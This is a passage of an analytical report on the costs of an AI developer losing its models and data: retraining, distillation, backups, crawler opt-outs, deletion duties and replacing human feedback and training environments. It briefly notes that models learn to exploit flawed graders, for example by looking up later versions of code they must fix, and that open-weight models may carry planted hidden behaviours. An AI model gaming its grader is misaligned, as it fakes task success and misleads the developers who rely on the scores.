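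That ratio has since changed. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could expand the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months, though it did not expect that pace to last much beyond a year. In the earlier example with heavy reinforcement learning, pretraining and the other efficient stages cost $0.64 billion of the $1.8 billion total, so a surviving base model would save at most about 36% of the bill. Developers that still protect the base model as the expensive part may be giving checkpoints from later stages too little protection.

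#### Outputs of a surviving model

A developer can train a new model on text written by another model, which AI companies loosely call distillation. The other model could be an older or smaller one of its own, or a competitor's. Epoch AI tentatively concludes from several pieces of evidence that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold. The size of the effect depends heavily on the test. When DeepSeek trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's outputs, their scores on a set of graduate-level science questions rose as much as they would have with several times the pretraining compute. On competition mathematics, the gain was equivalent to perhaps more than a hundred times the pretraining compute.

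The copies were still worse than R1, which answered 71.5% of the science questions correctly. After training on R1's outputs, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen reached 62.1% and the 1.5-billion-parameter version only 33.8%. Models made this way also tend to do worse on questions that require a wide range of facts, and the developer would probably still need large-scale reinforcement learning to get the best results. So distilling from a weaker surviving model gives the developer a good start but doesn't return it to the frontier.

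If the datasets survive, they may contain outputs that the lost model generated before the wipe, either as synthetic training data or in conversations that users allowed the company to keep. Training a new model on these outputs can recover some of the lost model's knowledge. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1. At four bytes per token, that is roughly 16 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. An offline archive of such outputs would be inexpensive protection against losing a model, although a thief could train on it too.

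Training on a competitor's outputs is more awkward. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from its models, so it would be embarrassing for Anthropic to do the same to OpenAI. A competitor may also withhold its most powerful model from the public.

#### An open-weight model

The quickest substitute is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The developer would skip months of pretraining and could apply its own post-training data straight away. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have followed the frontier at a fairly constant distance and are now some months behind. For a company with no model left to serve, a slightly old one tuned on its own data within weeks might be much better than nothing.

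Another developer's model would be a poor permanent replacement. The company's engineers would have to adapt their software to an unfamiliar architecture and would not know exactly what was in the training data. They would also have to look for hidden behaviours that someone had planted, which is difficult. A frontier developer would probably use such a model to keep some customers while it trained its own.

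### What the formula leaves out

Staff are the most obvious omission. In a study of four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost, including pay in company shares, and hardware for 47% to 67%. These proportions would exaggerate the staff cost of a rerun, since they cover everything from the first experiments to publication. If a rerun took 300 people six months, at $350,000 a year each, they would cost about $53 million, which is under 7% of the chip bill. That salary is roughly what Epoch AI says junior research scientists earn at OpenAI and Anthropic. Senior staff earn far more, but even at three times that salary, 300 people would cost much less than the chips.

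The delay to other projects matters more. If Anthropic used two-thirds of its estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents for research, a rerun on 200,000 of them would occupy a quarter of its research capacity for twelve weeks. Experiments planned for those chips would have to wait, as would the models that depend on them. Normally this delay would be the largest hidden loss from a rerun. After a complete wipe the loss would be smaller, because many of the experiments would have started from a checkpoint that no longer exists. The chips planned for those experiments would be idle anyway, and retraining would be the best use for them.

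#### Testing a different model

A rerun would produce a model with different weights from the lost one. Training starts from random numbers and takes the data in a shuffled order. Even if the team saved the settings that control both, the arithmetic would differ slightly. Computers round the result of each addition, so the total changes slightly when thousands of chips add the same numbers in a different order. Chips also fail at different moments in each run. These small differences grow over months of training.

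A retrained model would probably score about the same as the original on broad tests, since developers can predict average performance fairly well from the training recipe. Particular behaviours are harder to predict, and the new model might refuse different requests, make different mistakes or have a weakness that the original lacked. The company therefore couldn't rely on its safety tests of the lost model. It would have to repeat its tests for dangerous abilities, its attempts to break the safeguards and any checks by outside experts, then fix any problems found. Business customers would also have to retest their own products.

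No developer seems to have published the full cost of a round of safety testing. Testing probably uses little chip time compared with a training run, so its main effect would be to delay the model by weeks. The requirements could also have become stricter since the first model passed. According to Rijo, Anthropic warns in its amended prospectus that it may soon reach a threshold in its safety policy for AI that dramatically speeds up progress, which would bring additional rules into force. A rerun that started before Anthropic reached that threshold might finish after the additional rules had taken effect.

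### Retraining the old model or moving to its successor

A frontier developer nearly always has a better model in preparation. After a wipe, it may do better to use all its chips to train that model than to retrain the one it lost.

Leaving post-training aside, a successor that needs twice as many operations as the old model would take 167 days to train on the same 200,000 chips. Retraining the old model first would take 84 days and cost an extra $800 million, and the successor would then arrive on day 251 instead of day 167. In return, the developer would have the old model from day 84 until the better one arrived. That could be worthwhile for a company with no other product to sell, but a company with a released model still running on its servers would have little reason to do it.

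The developer can also get an early product out of the successor's own run. If the successor's methods are three times as efficient, a year's worth of progress at Epoch AI's rate, the run should match the old model after a third of the operations that the old model needed:

84 days ÷ 3 = 28 days

Staff could copy the checkpoint at that point, give it a short finishing stage like the one in Olmo 3's pretraining, and post-train it for release while the main run continued. The copy might be somewhat worse than the old model, because developers tune the schedule of a long run for its end rather than its first month. It would still cost far less than a separate rerun.

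OpenAI has made a similar choice without a wipe. According to Epoch AI, the company faced strong competition and lacked the time and the computing for experiments that it needed to apply its new post-training methods at the scale of GPT-4.5. It applied them to a smaller model instead, producing GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks. A company that had lost GPT-4.5 the summer GPT-5 came out would have wasted money by training it again.

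Some customers have built products around the old model's exact behaviour, and researchers may want to repeat experiments on it. Moving on to a newer model would not help them, and retraining would not help much either, because the retrained model would behave differently. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its released models. If every copy of Claude Opus 3's weights were lost, Anthropic could not keep that promise by retraining, however much computing it used.

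## Whether training datasets could be backed up or rebuilt

The retraining estimates so far assume that the developer still has its training data, but a wipe could destroy that too. The finished text that a model trains on is much smaller than the raw material, which runs to petabytes. People often overlook this difference and treat all training data as too large to back up, unlike weights, which fit on a portable drive.

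### How large the data is

At a rough four bytes per token, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens takes up:

15 × 10¹² tokens × 4 bytes = 60 × 10¹² bytes = 60 TB

The dataset would fit on three 20 TB hard drives and is only about as large as four full checkpoints of the trillion-parameter model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, has a slightly smaller public corpus of English web text called *FineWeb*. It has 15 trillion tokens in 44 TB, or about 2.9 bytes per token, which is probably low because of compression.

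The raw web pages behind such a corpus take up far more space. FineWeb draws on 96 of Common Crawl's snapshots of the web. *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Paris and Çelikkanat, 2026) lists one snapshot of 2.1 billion pages at about 91 TB for the compressed pages and about 6 TB for their plain text, so removing the page code and layout saves 93% of the space. Common Crawl puts its whole archive since 2008 at more than 10 PB, and FineWeb is less than half a percent of that size.

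Images and video add to the storage needed. Assuming 500 kilobytes per image and 1 gigabyte per hour of video, a billion images would fill 500 TB and a million hours of video would fill 1 PB.

Developers also keep several versions of the same material. Authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) describes how the company prepared books for training. Engineers copied each selected book from a central library, cleaned the copy, and turned the cleaned text into tokens. Training made so many more copies that Anthropic told the court it would be impractical to estimate the number.

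This duplication takes up space, but it could help after a wipe. If the tokenised version survived, the developer could train on it immediately, or convert it back to text with the dictionary that links tokens to words. Every server that runs the model needs that dictionary, so it would probably survive with the released weights.

Meta's storage system for Llama 3 could hold 240 PB, enough for 4,000 copies of a 60 TB corpus. A frontier developer that trains on video and keeps its raw crawls could plausibly have tens or hundreds of petabytes of data.

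### What a backup would cost

Over a connection of 100 gigabits a second, copying one petabyte takes:

10¹⁵ bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

This assumes the storage can supply data that fast. With fast enough storage, South Korea's G-Drive, the government archive that burned without a backup, could have sent its 858 TB over such a connection in about 19 hours.

The table uses a price of $1 per terabyte a month, which is about what Amazon has charged for years for its slowest archive storage in the United States. The last column shows how expensive a loss would have to be to justify the storage bill, assuming, as before, an invented 0.5% chance of a wipe each year.

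| Amount of data | Copying time | Storage for a year | Smallest loss that justifies the storage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 TB | 80 minutes | $720 | $144,000 |
| 1 PB | 22 hours | $12,000 | $2.4 million |
| 10 PB | 9 days | $120,000 | $24 million |
| 100 PB | 93 days | $1.2 million | $240 million |

A finished corpus passes this test, because a frontier developer would lose far more than $144,000 if it had to rebuild one. It would pass even if storage cost ten times as much. The corpus also doesn't change, so staff need to copy it only once.

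The case for backing up 100 PB is weaker. The developer could afford it, since a year's storage would cost 0.15% of the illustrative $800 million training run. But much of the material may be free to download again, and doing so would rarely cost the developer $240 million. The case is stronger if a missing dataset would hold up a whole training run, because the loss then includes the cost of the delay.

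Getting the data back costs extra. At an assumed $50 per terabyte for retrieval and transfer, 60 TB would cost $3,000 and 100 PB would cost $5 million. The developer could start training before all the data arrived. A run that reads 60 TB of text over 84 days uses about 0.7 TB a day, which a 100-gigabit connection can deliver in about a minute.

### Which layers to keep

A developer that can protect only one version of its data should protect the final corpus, stored in the order in which training reads it. The team can then repeat the run without preparing the data again.

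The next priority is the filtering code and the source lists, which record where each document came from. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) uses a public example, FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that scores highest for educational value. Each passage comes with its exact web address and the date Common Crawl collected it. Anyone with those addresses and dates can fetch the same versions of the pages from Common Crawl's archive. A list of 15 billion pages at 100 bytes per entry would take only 1.5 TB.

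The code alone is not quite enough. To build FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had a language model score half a million passages, trained a much smaller model on those scores, and used it to score the rest. A team that kept the code but lost the smaller model would have to train another, which would select a slightly different set of pages, so the backup should include that model too.

| Layer | Illustrative size | What the developer would do without a backup |
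|---|---|---|
| Final text corpus | 60 TB | Regenerate it from the other layers, with some gaps |
| Filtering code, scoring models and source lists | 2 TB | Repeat the experiments that chose the filters |
| Pages from public crawls | 10 PB | Download them again |
| Pages from the developer's own crawler | 10 PB | Visit the sites again and accept that some pages have gone |
| Scans of two million books | 200 TB | Buy and scan other copies |

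The developer's own crawl is the hardest dataset to make a backup decision about, because it is large and partly irreplaceable. One compromise is to keep only the plain text. At Common Crawl's ratio of text to raw pages, the text from a 10 PB crawl would be about 0.7 PB and cost roughly $8,000 a year to store. The team would lose the images and could not use later software to extract tables or formulas better.

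### Downloading and filtering again

At 100 gigabits a second, a developer could download all 10 PB of Common Crawl's archive in about nine days, if the host could send it that fast. Someone who wiped the developer's files probably couldn't damage the archive, because the developer doesn't control it. But Common Crawl has about 18 staff and gets most of its money from one family foundation. It keeps the data in a single Amazon region in Virginia, through a sponsorship programme. A developer with no other backup would depend on a small charity surviving and keeping its sponsor.

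Common Crawl's public archive also truncates long files. It cut them off at about one megabyte until March 2025 and now cuts them off at about five. A developer whose own crawler had saved long documents in full might recover only the beginning of some of them from the archive.

Once the pages have arrived, the developer has to filter them again. As an illustration, suppose that it runs a scoring model with 100 million parameters over 15 trillion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so at 15% utilisation of an H100:

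2 × 10⁸ × 15 × 10¹² = 3 × 10²¹ operations

3 × 10²¹ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.15 × 3,600) ≈ 5,600 chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $11,000. Scoring with a model 100 times as large would cost $1.1 million. Extracting the text and removing duplicates would cost extra, mostly for ordinary processors.

Choosing the filters costs more than running this one. The FineWeb team trained about 200 small test models and 15 larger ones to compare filters, using more than 120,000 chip-hours, or about $240,000 at the same price. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues) reports that FineWeb produces better models than other open datasets. Several of those datasets also come from Common Crawl, so much of the advantage probably comes from the filtering. A frontier developer will have spent far more on such comparisons, and would have to repeat some of them if it lost both the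 code and the results.

Text that other models generated is more expensive to replace. If a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token it writes, at 5% utilisation, a trillion tokens would take:

2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² = 2 × 10²³ operations

2 × 10²³ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.05 × 3,600) ≈ 1.1 million chip-hours

That comes to about $2.2 million, which a large developer could easily pay, but the developer also needs a model to do the writing. Some of Anthropic's synthetic data came from models that it never released. If the wipe also destroyed those models, the company would have to use another model, and a newer one might produce better text. The new text would still differ from the old, so the team would need to test its effect on training.

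### Sites that have closed to crawlers

Crawling the original sites again works less well each year. Most sites that refuse AI crawlers do so in robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers may visit. Crawlers don't have to obey it, but the larger AI companies generally say they do.

Many more websites began to block AI crawlers in 2023. The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group, audited 14,000 websites behind three public training corpora. Its paper, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), reports that in mid-2023 about 1% of the corpora's tokens came from sites that completely barred at least one major AI or archiving crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%, and among the sites that supplied the most text it was 20–33%. Terms of service were stricter and restricted about 45% of C4, one of the three corpora, though crawlers mostly ignore them.

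How much lost web data a developer could collect again depends on how many sites block its crawlers. Among C4's largest sources in April 2024, sites that barred OpenAI's crawlers held 25.9% of the tokens, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic's and 4.1% for Meta's. If all three companies had lost their web data that month and respected robots.txt, OpenAI would have had the most trouble replacing it.

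Newer surveys give very different percentages, largely because they count different sites. The table lists the share of sites that refuse AI training or a particular crawler. Zyte, which published *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), sells web-scraping services. Lawenda's *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) covers more than three million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany.

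| Survey | Sites | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | Thousand most visited | 25.2% (OpenAI's training crawler) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | Million most visited | 10.6% (OpenAI's training crawler), 9.5% (Common Crawl's) |
| Zyte, 2026 | 11,100 landing pages | 8.4% (OpenAI's training crawler), 7.3% (Common Crawl's) |
| Lawenda, 2026 | National lists for five countries | 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic (any AI training opt-out) |

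The low national figures should not reassure a developer much, because most of the sites counted are small, while the sites that opt out tend to be popular and have a lot of good text. Lawenda also found that lists of sites from Common Crawl miss about a third of Slovak opt-outs, because a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler never gets onto the list.

The best measure of how hard a corpus would be to rebuild is the share of its text that a crawler could no longer collect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu and found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had closed to Common Crawl by August 2025. Anyone who lost the corpus and rebuilt it from the live web would therefore lose at least a fifth of that older text, along with pages that had changed or vanished.

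Many site owners never chose to opt out, since defaults set by shop platforms and hosting companies accounted for 78% of the Czech opt-outs and 71% of the Slovak ones. One company's policy change can therefore close thousands of sites at once. The most important case is Cloudflare, which carries traffic for more than a fifth of the web. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that the company began blocking training crawlers by default on new domains in 2025, though Lawenda says that it asks new customers whether to block them. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) announced that, from 15 September 2026, the default would be to block them on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare can enforce blocks in its own network, so surveys of robots.txt may miss them.

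The effect of these closures on models is less clear. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in the educational quality of web text. The share of FineWeb good enough for the educational subset rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. Common Crawl cites a 2025 study in which respecting opt-outs made almost no difference to a model's general knowledge. The effect on news is greater. Over half of the outlets that a media-rating site considers highly factual refuse OpenAI's training crawler, and such outlets' share of FineWeb fell from 0.46% to 0.26% between 2020 and 2025. A developer that rebuilt its corpus from the live web would probably get a model with similar general ability but weaker coverage of good journalism.

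Old snapshots avoid most of this problem, because closing a site today doesn't remove its pages from past crawls. EU law may complicate downloading them again. It allows companies to mine text they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out in machine-readable form, and the AI Act requires developers to respect those opt-outs. Downloading an old archive again makes a new copy, so a cautious lawyer might tell the company to leave out every site that has opted out since the first download.

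A new crawl also contains more text written by AI, and training on too much of it can make models worse, a problem researchers call model collapse. Snapshots from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 help here as well, since they contain little chatbot text. New snapshots also revisit many old addresses. In the June 2026 crawl, 23% of the pages (479 million of 2.1 billion) had addresses that Common Crawl had never visited, though the others may have changed since the last visit. The rise in educational quality that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found is weak evidence against a decline, because a scoring model may give higher scores to chatbots' tidy, explanatory style.

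### Licensed data and scanned books

A publisher that has sold data to a developer normally still has the original. The contract determines whether it has to deliver a second copy and at what price. According to Weiss and colleagues, publishers and AI companies have signed more than 50 agreements since 2023, most of them individually negotiated. Some would presumably allow a new delivery for a small fee. Others may have expired, and a publisher that knew its customer had lost everything could demand a higher price.

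An existing licence can also keep a site open to a developer's crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that The Wall Street Journal, The Washington Post and Le Monde allowed OpenAI's crawlers but blocked others. OpenAI could have collected those pages again when most of its rivals could not.

Anthropic's scanned books are an unusual case because the company destroyed the originals. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on millions of print books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and discarded the paper, and Anthropic meant to keep the files forever.

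*Project Panama* (Saueurs, 2026), citing internal documents, reports that Anthropic's executives wanted the books for their professionally edited human writing, which would teach its models to write well and help avoid model collapse. One scanning contractor said that the company wanted to convert between 500,000 and two million books in six months, or about 11,000 a day at the upper end.

If the scans disappeared, Anthropic would have no paper to go back to, but it could usually buy another copy of the same book. beSpacific's *Inside an AI start-up’s plan to scan and dispose of millions* quotes The Washington Post as reporting that Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on buying and cutting up the books within about a year. Suppose that a replacement costs $15, including scanning:

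2 million books × $15 = $30 million

At 100 megabytes per scan, the same books would fill 200 TB and cost $2,400 a year to store. The text alone, at half a megabyte per book, would fit in 1 TB. Of all the material a developer collects, these books are perhaps the most worth backing up, because rebuilding the collection would take months and cost thousands of times as much as storing it. Some out-of-print titles might be impossible to find again.

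The judge approved the scanning partly because each digital file replaced a paper book without adding another copy, so a company might want legal advice on how many backup copies it can keep. Pirated books are a clearer problem. Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million of those, and the settlement in the same case requires it to destroy its pirated copies of the authors' works. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) approved the settlement in July, but Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) notes that several people have appealed, so the destruction may not be due yet.

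A developer that locked a disputed dataset in write-once storage for ten years might be unable to obey a court order to delete it. It could avoid the problem by storing data of doubtful origin separately, or by encrypting each collection with its own key and destroying the key when it has to delete the data.

Anthropic told the court that it had not used the two pirated libraries covered by the settlement to train any model it sold. If that is true, destroying the libraries should not affect its products. One author also asked for AI models to be deleted, but the court ruled that this went beyond what the settlement could provide.

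A developer can't get its own users' data from an outside supplier. It could collect new conversations from people who agree to it, but it couldn't collect the old ones again, and the same is true of much preference data.

### What happened when OpenAI deleted training data

OpenAI has deliberately deleted training data. According to *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2026), a ruling by the federal judge in a group of copyright cases, an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis in 2018. OpenAI made two datasets from them, Books1 and Books2, and used both to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It stopped using the datasets in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022. The news site ArcaMax reports that they probably held more than 100,000 books and are the only training datasets OpenAI says it has ever deleted.

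The models still worked after OpenAI deleted their book data. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) says that it removed the datasets in July 2022, before it had decided to launch ChatGPT. ChatGPT, its greatest commercial success, launched that November on GPT-3.5, which had been trained on the deleted data. The company says that GPT-3.5 was the last model to use the data and that none of its current models did.

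OpenAI's deletion of two datasets is good evidence that a developer can sell a finished model without its training data. It is weaker evidence about the effects of a wipe, because OpenAI chose datasets it no longer needed and kept everything else. Nobody had to retrain GPT-3.5 without the deleted datasets, so we can't tell from this case how much worse the result would have been. A wipe would also destroy the data the company was using for its next model.

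In a March 2024 letter, reproduced by the legal blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), OpenAI's lawyers said that the company had not yet found any copies of the book datasets. They said it was gathering information about what the datasets had contained so that it could assemble a substitute if no copies were found. A source list would provide the same kind of information after a wipe. By July 2025, a company witness had testified that OpenAI had recovered the datasets.

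OpenAI says it has handed over all the data from both datasets that it used for GPT-3, and that GPT-3.5 used a subset. The authors suing it say the recovered versions are incomplete. One employee's original download is still missing. OpenAI says staff either didn't keep it at the time or didn't copy it over when the company moved to new systems on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Data can evidently be lost in an ordinary move between systems without anyone deciding to delete it.

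The main consequence of the deletion has been a legal dispute. The authors suing OpenAI wanted to know why it had deleted the datasets, and the company refused to disclose messages containing its lawyers' advice. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ruled that OpenAI had given up its right to keep those messages confidential. District Judge Stein reversed that decision in February 2026, more than three years after the deletion.

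US courts expect a company to preserve relevant evidence once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Authors are already suing several of the largest AI companies, so those companies may have to keep some of their old datasets even if they don't plan to train on them again. A developer that lost its data in an attack would have a better explanation than one that deleted it deliberately, but it might still be unable to show what data it had trained its models on.

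## What human feedback and training environments would cost to replace

Unlike web pages and books, most post-training data exists only because a developer paid someone to produce it or because its users produced it while using the product. A developer that lost this data could not download it from a public archive and would have to pay for much of the work again.

### What the material consists of

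The simplest item is a comparison of two answers. In the procedure that *Llama 2* (2023) describes for an earlier family of Meta's models, a paid annotator wrote a request, read answers from two versions of the model, chose the better one and marked how much better it was. Meta used these choices to train reward models, which give any answer a score. For each comparison, training tries to reduce this quantity:

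loss = −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 if both answers get the same score and 0.05 if the chosen answer scores 3 points higher. A trained reward model can then score new answers without anyone reading them, so a developer that lost its comparisons but kept its reward model would still have much of what it paid the annotators for.

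Annotators also write complete answers for the model to imitate. Meta stopped collecting these after 27,540, because tens of thousands were enough for good results.

Training environments take more work. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment suppliers and AI developers for an Epoch AI newsletter. They give the example of a replica of the Airbnb website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. A grader, usually automatic, then checks the answer. If no simple program can do this, another AI model can mark the attempt against a grading guide. A replica of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

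The last group of records, which includes ratings, corrections and repeated requests, comes from people using software. Some companies also record their own staff. Meta tracked employees' mouse movements and keystrokes to train AI (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*).

### Small files in many places

Text comparisons take up very little space. At a generous 10 kilobytes each:

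3 million comparisons × 10 kilobytes = 30 gigabytes

Meta had 1,418,091 comparisons of two answers for Llama 2. On average, the conversation and one answer came to about 800 tokens, and the second answer added about 234. At four bytes per token, the whole collection was about 5.9 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. The comparisons for Llama 3 were somewhat longer, at about 5.3 kilobytes each, calculated the same way from the averages in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*.

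Environments are larger because they include software. If each of 100,000 coding tasks needed 2 GB of files, the files would take up 200 TB and cost $2,400 a year to store, the same as the two million scanned books. The real total would be smaller because many tasks share the same files.

The harder problem is keeping backups current, because the records keep changing. Meta's comparisons arrived in weekly batches, so a three-month-old backup would have lacked about 13 batches, including the comparisons for the newest version of the model. The records are also scattered. A developer may keep the comparisons in its own database, the annotator instructions in a shared document and the graders in a code repository, while the latest work is in a supplier's labelling tool.

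A backup that misses part of the feedback data can make the rest misleading. In 35% of Meta's safety comparisons, both answers were unsafe, and the annotator chose the better of the two. Meta used a separate label to record that both were unsafe. If the choices survived but the labels didn't, a new team might mistake those choices for approval of unsafe answers.

### Deletion duties and backups that nobody can alter

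Write-once storage locks a file until a set date, so a developer that stores user conversations this way may be unable to delete them when it has promised to. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that when a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, the company schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has to keep the conversation for legal or security reasons. If OpenAI had locked a copy for a year the day before the user deleted the conversation, it could not delete that copy within 30 days.

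A short lock would avoid the conflict. If a developer made a copy every week and locked each one for 21 days, the last copy to include a deleted conversation would expire within 21 days of the deletion, inside the 30-day limit. But the developer would never have a copy more than three weeks old, so if an intruder altered the records for a month before anyone noticed, every copy could contain altered records.

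As with disputed datasets, the developer could instead encrypt each person's records with a separate key and destroy it on request. The records could then stay locked for years. The keys themselves need a backup with a short lock, or the destroyed ones would survive too. Fortunately, they are tiny:

1 billion users × 32 bytes per key = 32 gigabytes

A developer could copy that every day. Whether destroying a key counts as deletion would depend on the law and the company's promises.

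Paid annotators' work raises fewer of these problems. Meta says its written examples for Llama 2 contained no Meta user data, and a developer can usually remove an annotator's name without making a comparison less useful. The developer could therefore put most purchased data in long-term locked storage and use the more complicated arrangements only for users' conversations.

Courts can also require a developer to keep data instead of destroying it. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. According to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025), the judge wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence of copyright infringement. The order covered conversations that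 users had deleted themselves, but not the conversations of large business and university customers.

OpenAI's duty to keep new output ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep saving output from accounts linked to a list of websites.

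This archive would be little help after a wipe, even if it survived. OpenAI says that it stores the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team can access, and that it can use the data only to meet legal obligations. That rules out training a new model. But the case gives developers another reason to prefer short locks, because an owner can normally extend a lock but not shorten it. With short locks, a company could keep its ordinary promise to delete data and still obey a court order to stop deleting it.

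### The price of doing the work again

The labour cost of replacing human data is:

cost = number of items × minutes per item ÷ 60 × hourly rate + quality control

A developer that buys the work from a supplier also pays the supplier's margin. Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, recruits professionals to write tasks and judge models' answers. It pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors and had a gross margin of 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of financial documents obtained by The Information. Dividing the labour cost by 0.67 therefore gives a rough purchase price.

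For ordinary comparisons, assume that each takes six minutes at $30 an hour, and that a second person repeats one in five as a check:

3 million × 6 ÷ 60 × $30 = $9 million

$9 million + $1.8 million for checking = $10.8 million

$10.8 million ÷ 0.67 ≈ $16 million

For expert tasks, assume that a specialist paid $100 an hour needs eight hours to write the task, its solution and its grading guide. Another specialist then spends three hours solving it without seeing the answer and two hours looking for ways to cheat the grader:

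50,000 × 480 ÷ 60 × $100 = $40 million

$40 million + $25 million for checking = $65 million

$65 million ÷ 0.67 ≈ $97 million

That is about $1,940 per task, near the top of the $200 to $2,000 range that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave as the usual price. At $200 each, the 50,000 tasks would cost $10 million.

| | Ordinary comparisons | Expert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 3 million | 50,000 |
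| Hours of work, with checking | 360,000 | 650,000 |
| Purchase price | $16 million | $97 million |
| Time needed by 2,000 people | 6 weeks at 30 hours a week | 16 weeks at 20 hours a week |

The developer would also need the replicas of websites and software products in which some of the tasks take place. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, says that a replica of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said a good replica of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000. At those prices, 300 replicas would cost between $6 million and $90 million.

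More money would not necessarily produce the tasks much faster. Mercor says it has more than five million experts in its network, so finding 2,000 would not be hard. The founder of one supplier told Barber and Denain that managing the experts and checking their work is the difficult part. A researcher at an AI developer worried that contractors might use a chatbot to do the work. A grader also needs many rounds of testing, because models learn to exploit its mistakes. In one common trick, the model looks up later versions of the code it is supposed to fix.

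A developer in a hurry might be tempted to buy cheaper tasks. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that this is a false economy. It assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, using 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens, and that the developer uses the task in five training runs:

500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per run

$480 × 5 = $2,400

On those figures, a developer that replaced 50,000 tasks for $10 million instead of $97 million would save $87 million, but would still spend $120 million on compute to train on them. Mechanize sells environments, and $15 per million tokens looks more like what customers pay than what a developer spends, so the compute figure may be too high. The argument for buying better tasks still holds at a much lower compute cost if bad tasks spoil a whole training run.

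### What developers spend

Together, the examples would cost about $200 million to replace, using the most expensive replicas. That is probably too low for the largest developers. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. If Anthropic spent that much and lost everything it bought, replacing it at the same prices would cost more than the illustrative $800 million training run.

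Suppliers' revenue also suggests large collections. The data-labelling company Surge AI took in more than $1 billion in 2024, and its rival Scale AI took in $870 million, Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters. Mercor has grown quickly since then. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts its gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind:

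$614 million × 0.91 ≈ $559 million

Mercor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation to take AI agent evaluation*). Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that it reached $3 billion by the end of October. That is $250 million a month from all customers, so a $1 billion order would take up Mercor's entire business for four months. The developer could spread the order over several suppliers, but its rivals would compete for the same reviewers.

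Though large for a data budget, these sums are small compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026, so $1 billion would be about 5% of that.

A developer that lost its training tasks but kept its newest model would not need to replace the easy tasks it had bought. A model learns little from a task it nearly always passes, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the success rate reaches about 70%. If the developer had lost its models too, it would need easy tasks again, because a weaker model learns nothing from harder tasks if it fails every attempt.

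### Copies held by suppliers

A developer could recover some purchased material without redoing the work. A supplier that sells the same environment to several developers has to keep a copy, and could probably deliver another within days. Mercor advertises off-the-shelf data on its website. In an article there, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, co-founder Foody (2026) writes that Deeptune, which Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. Losing replicas like these would be a serious setback for a customer that had to rebuild them from scratch, but would do little harm if the supplier still sold them.

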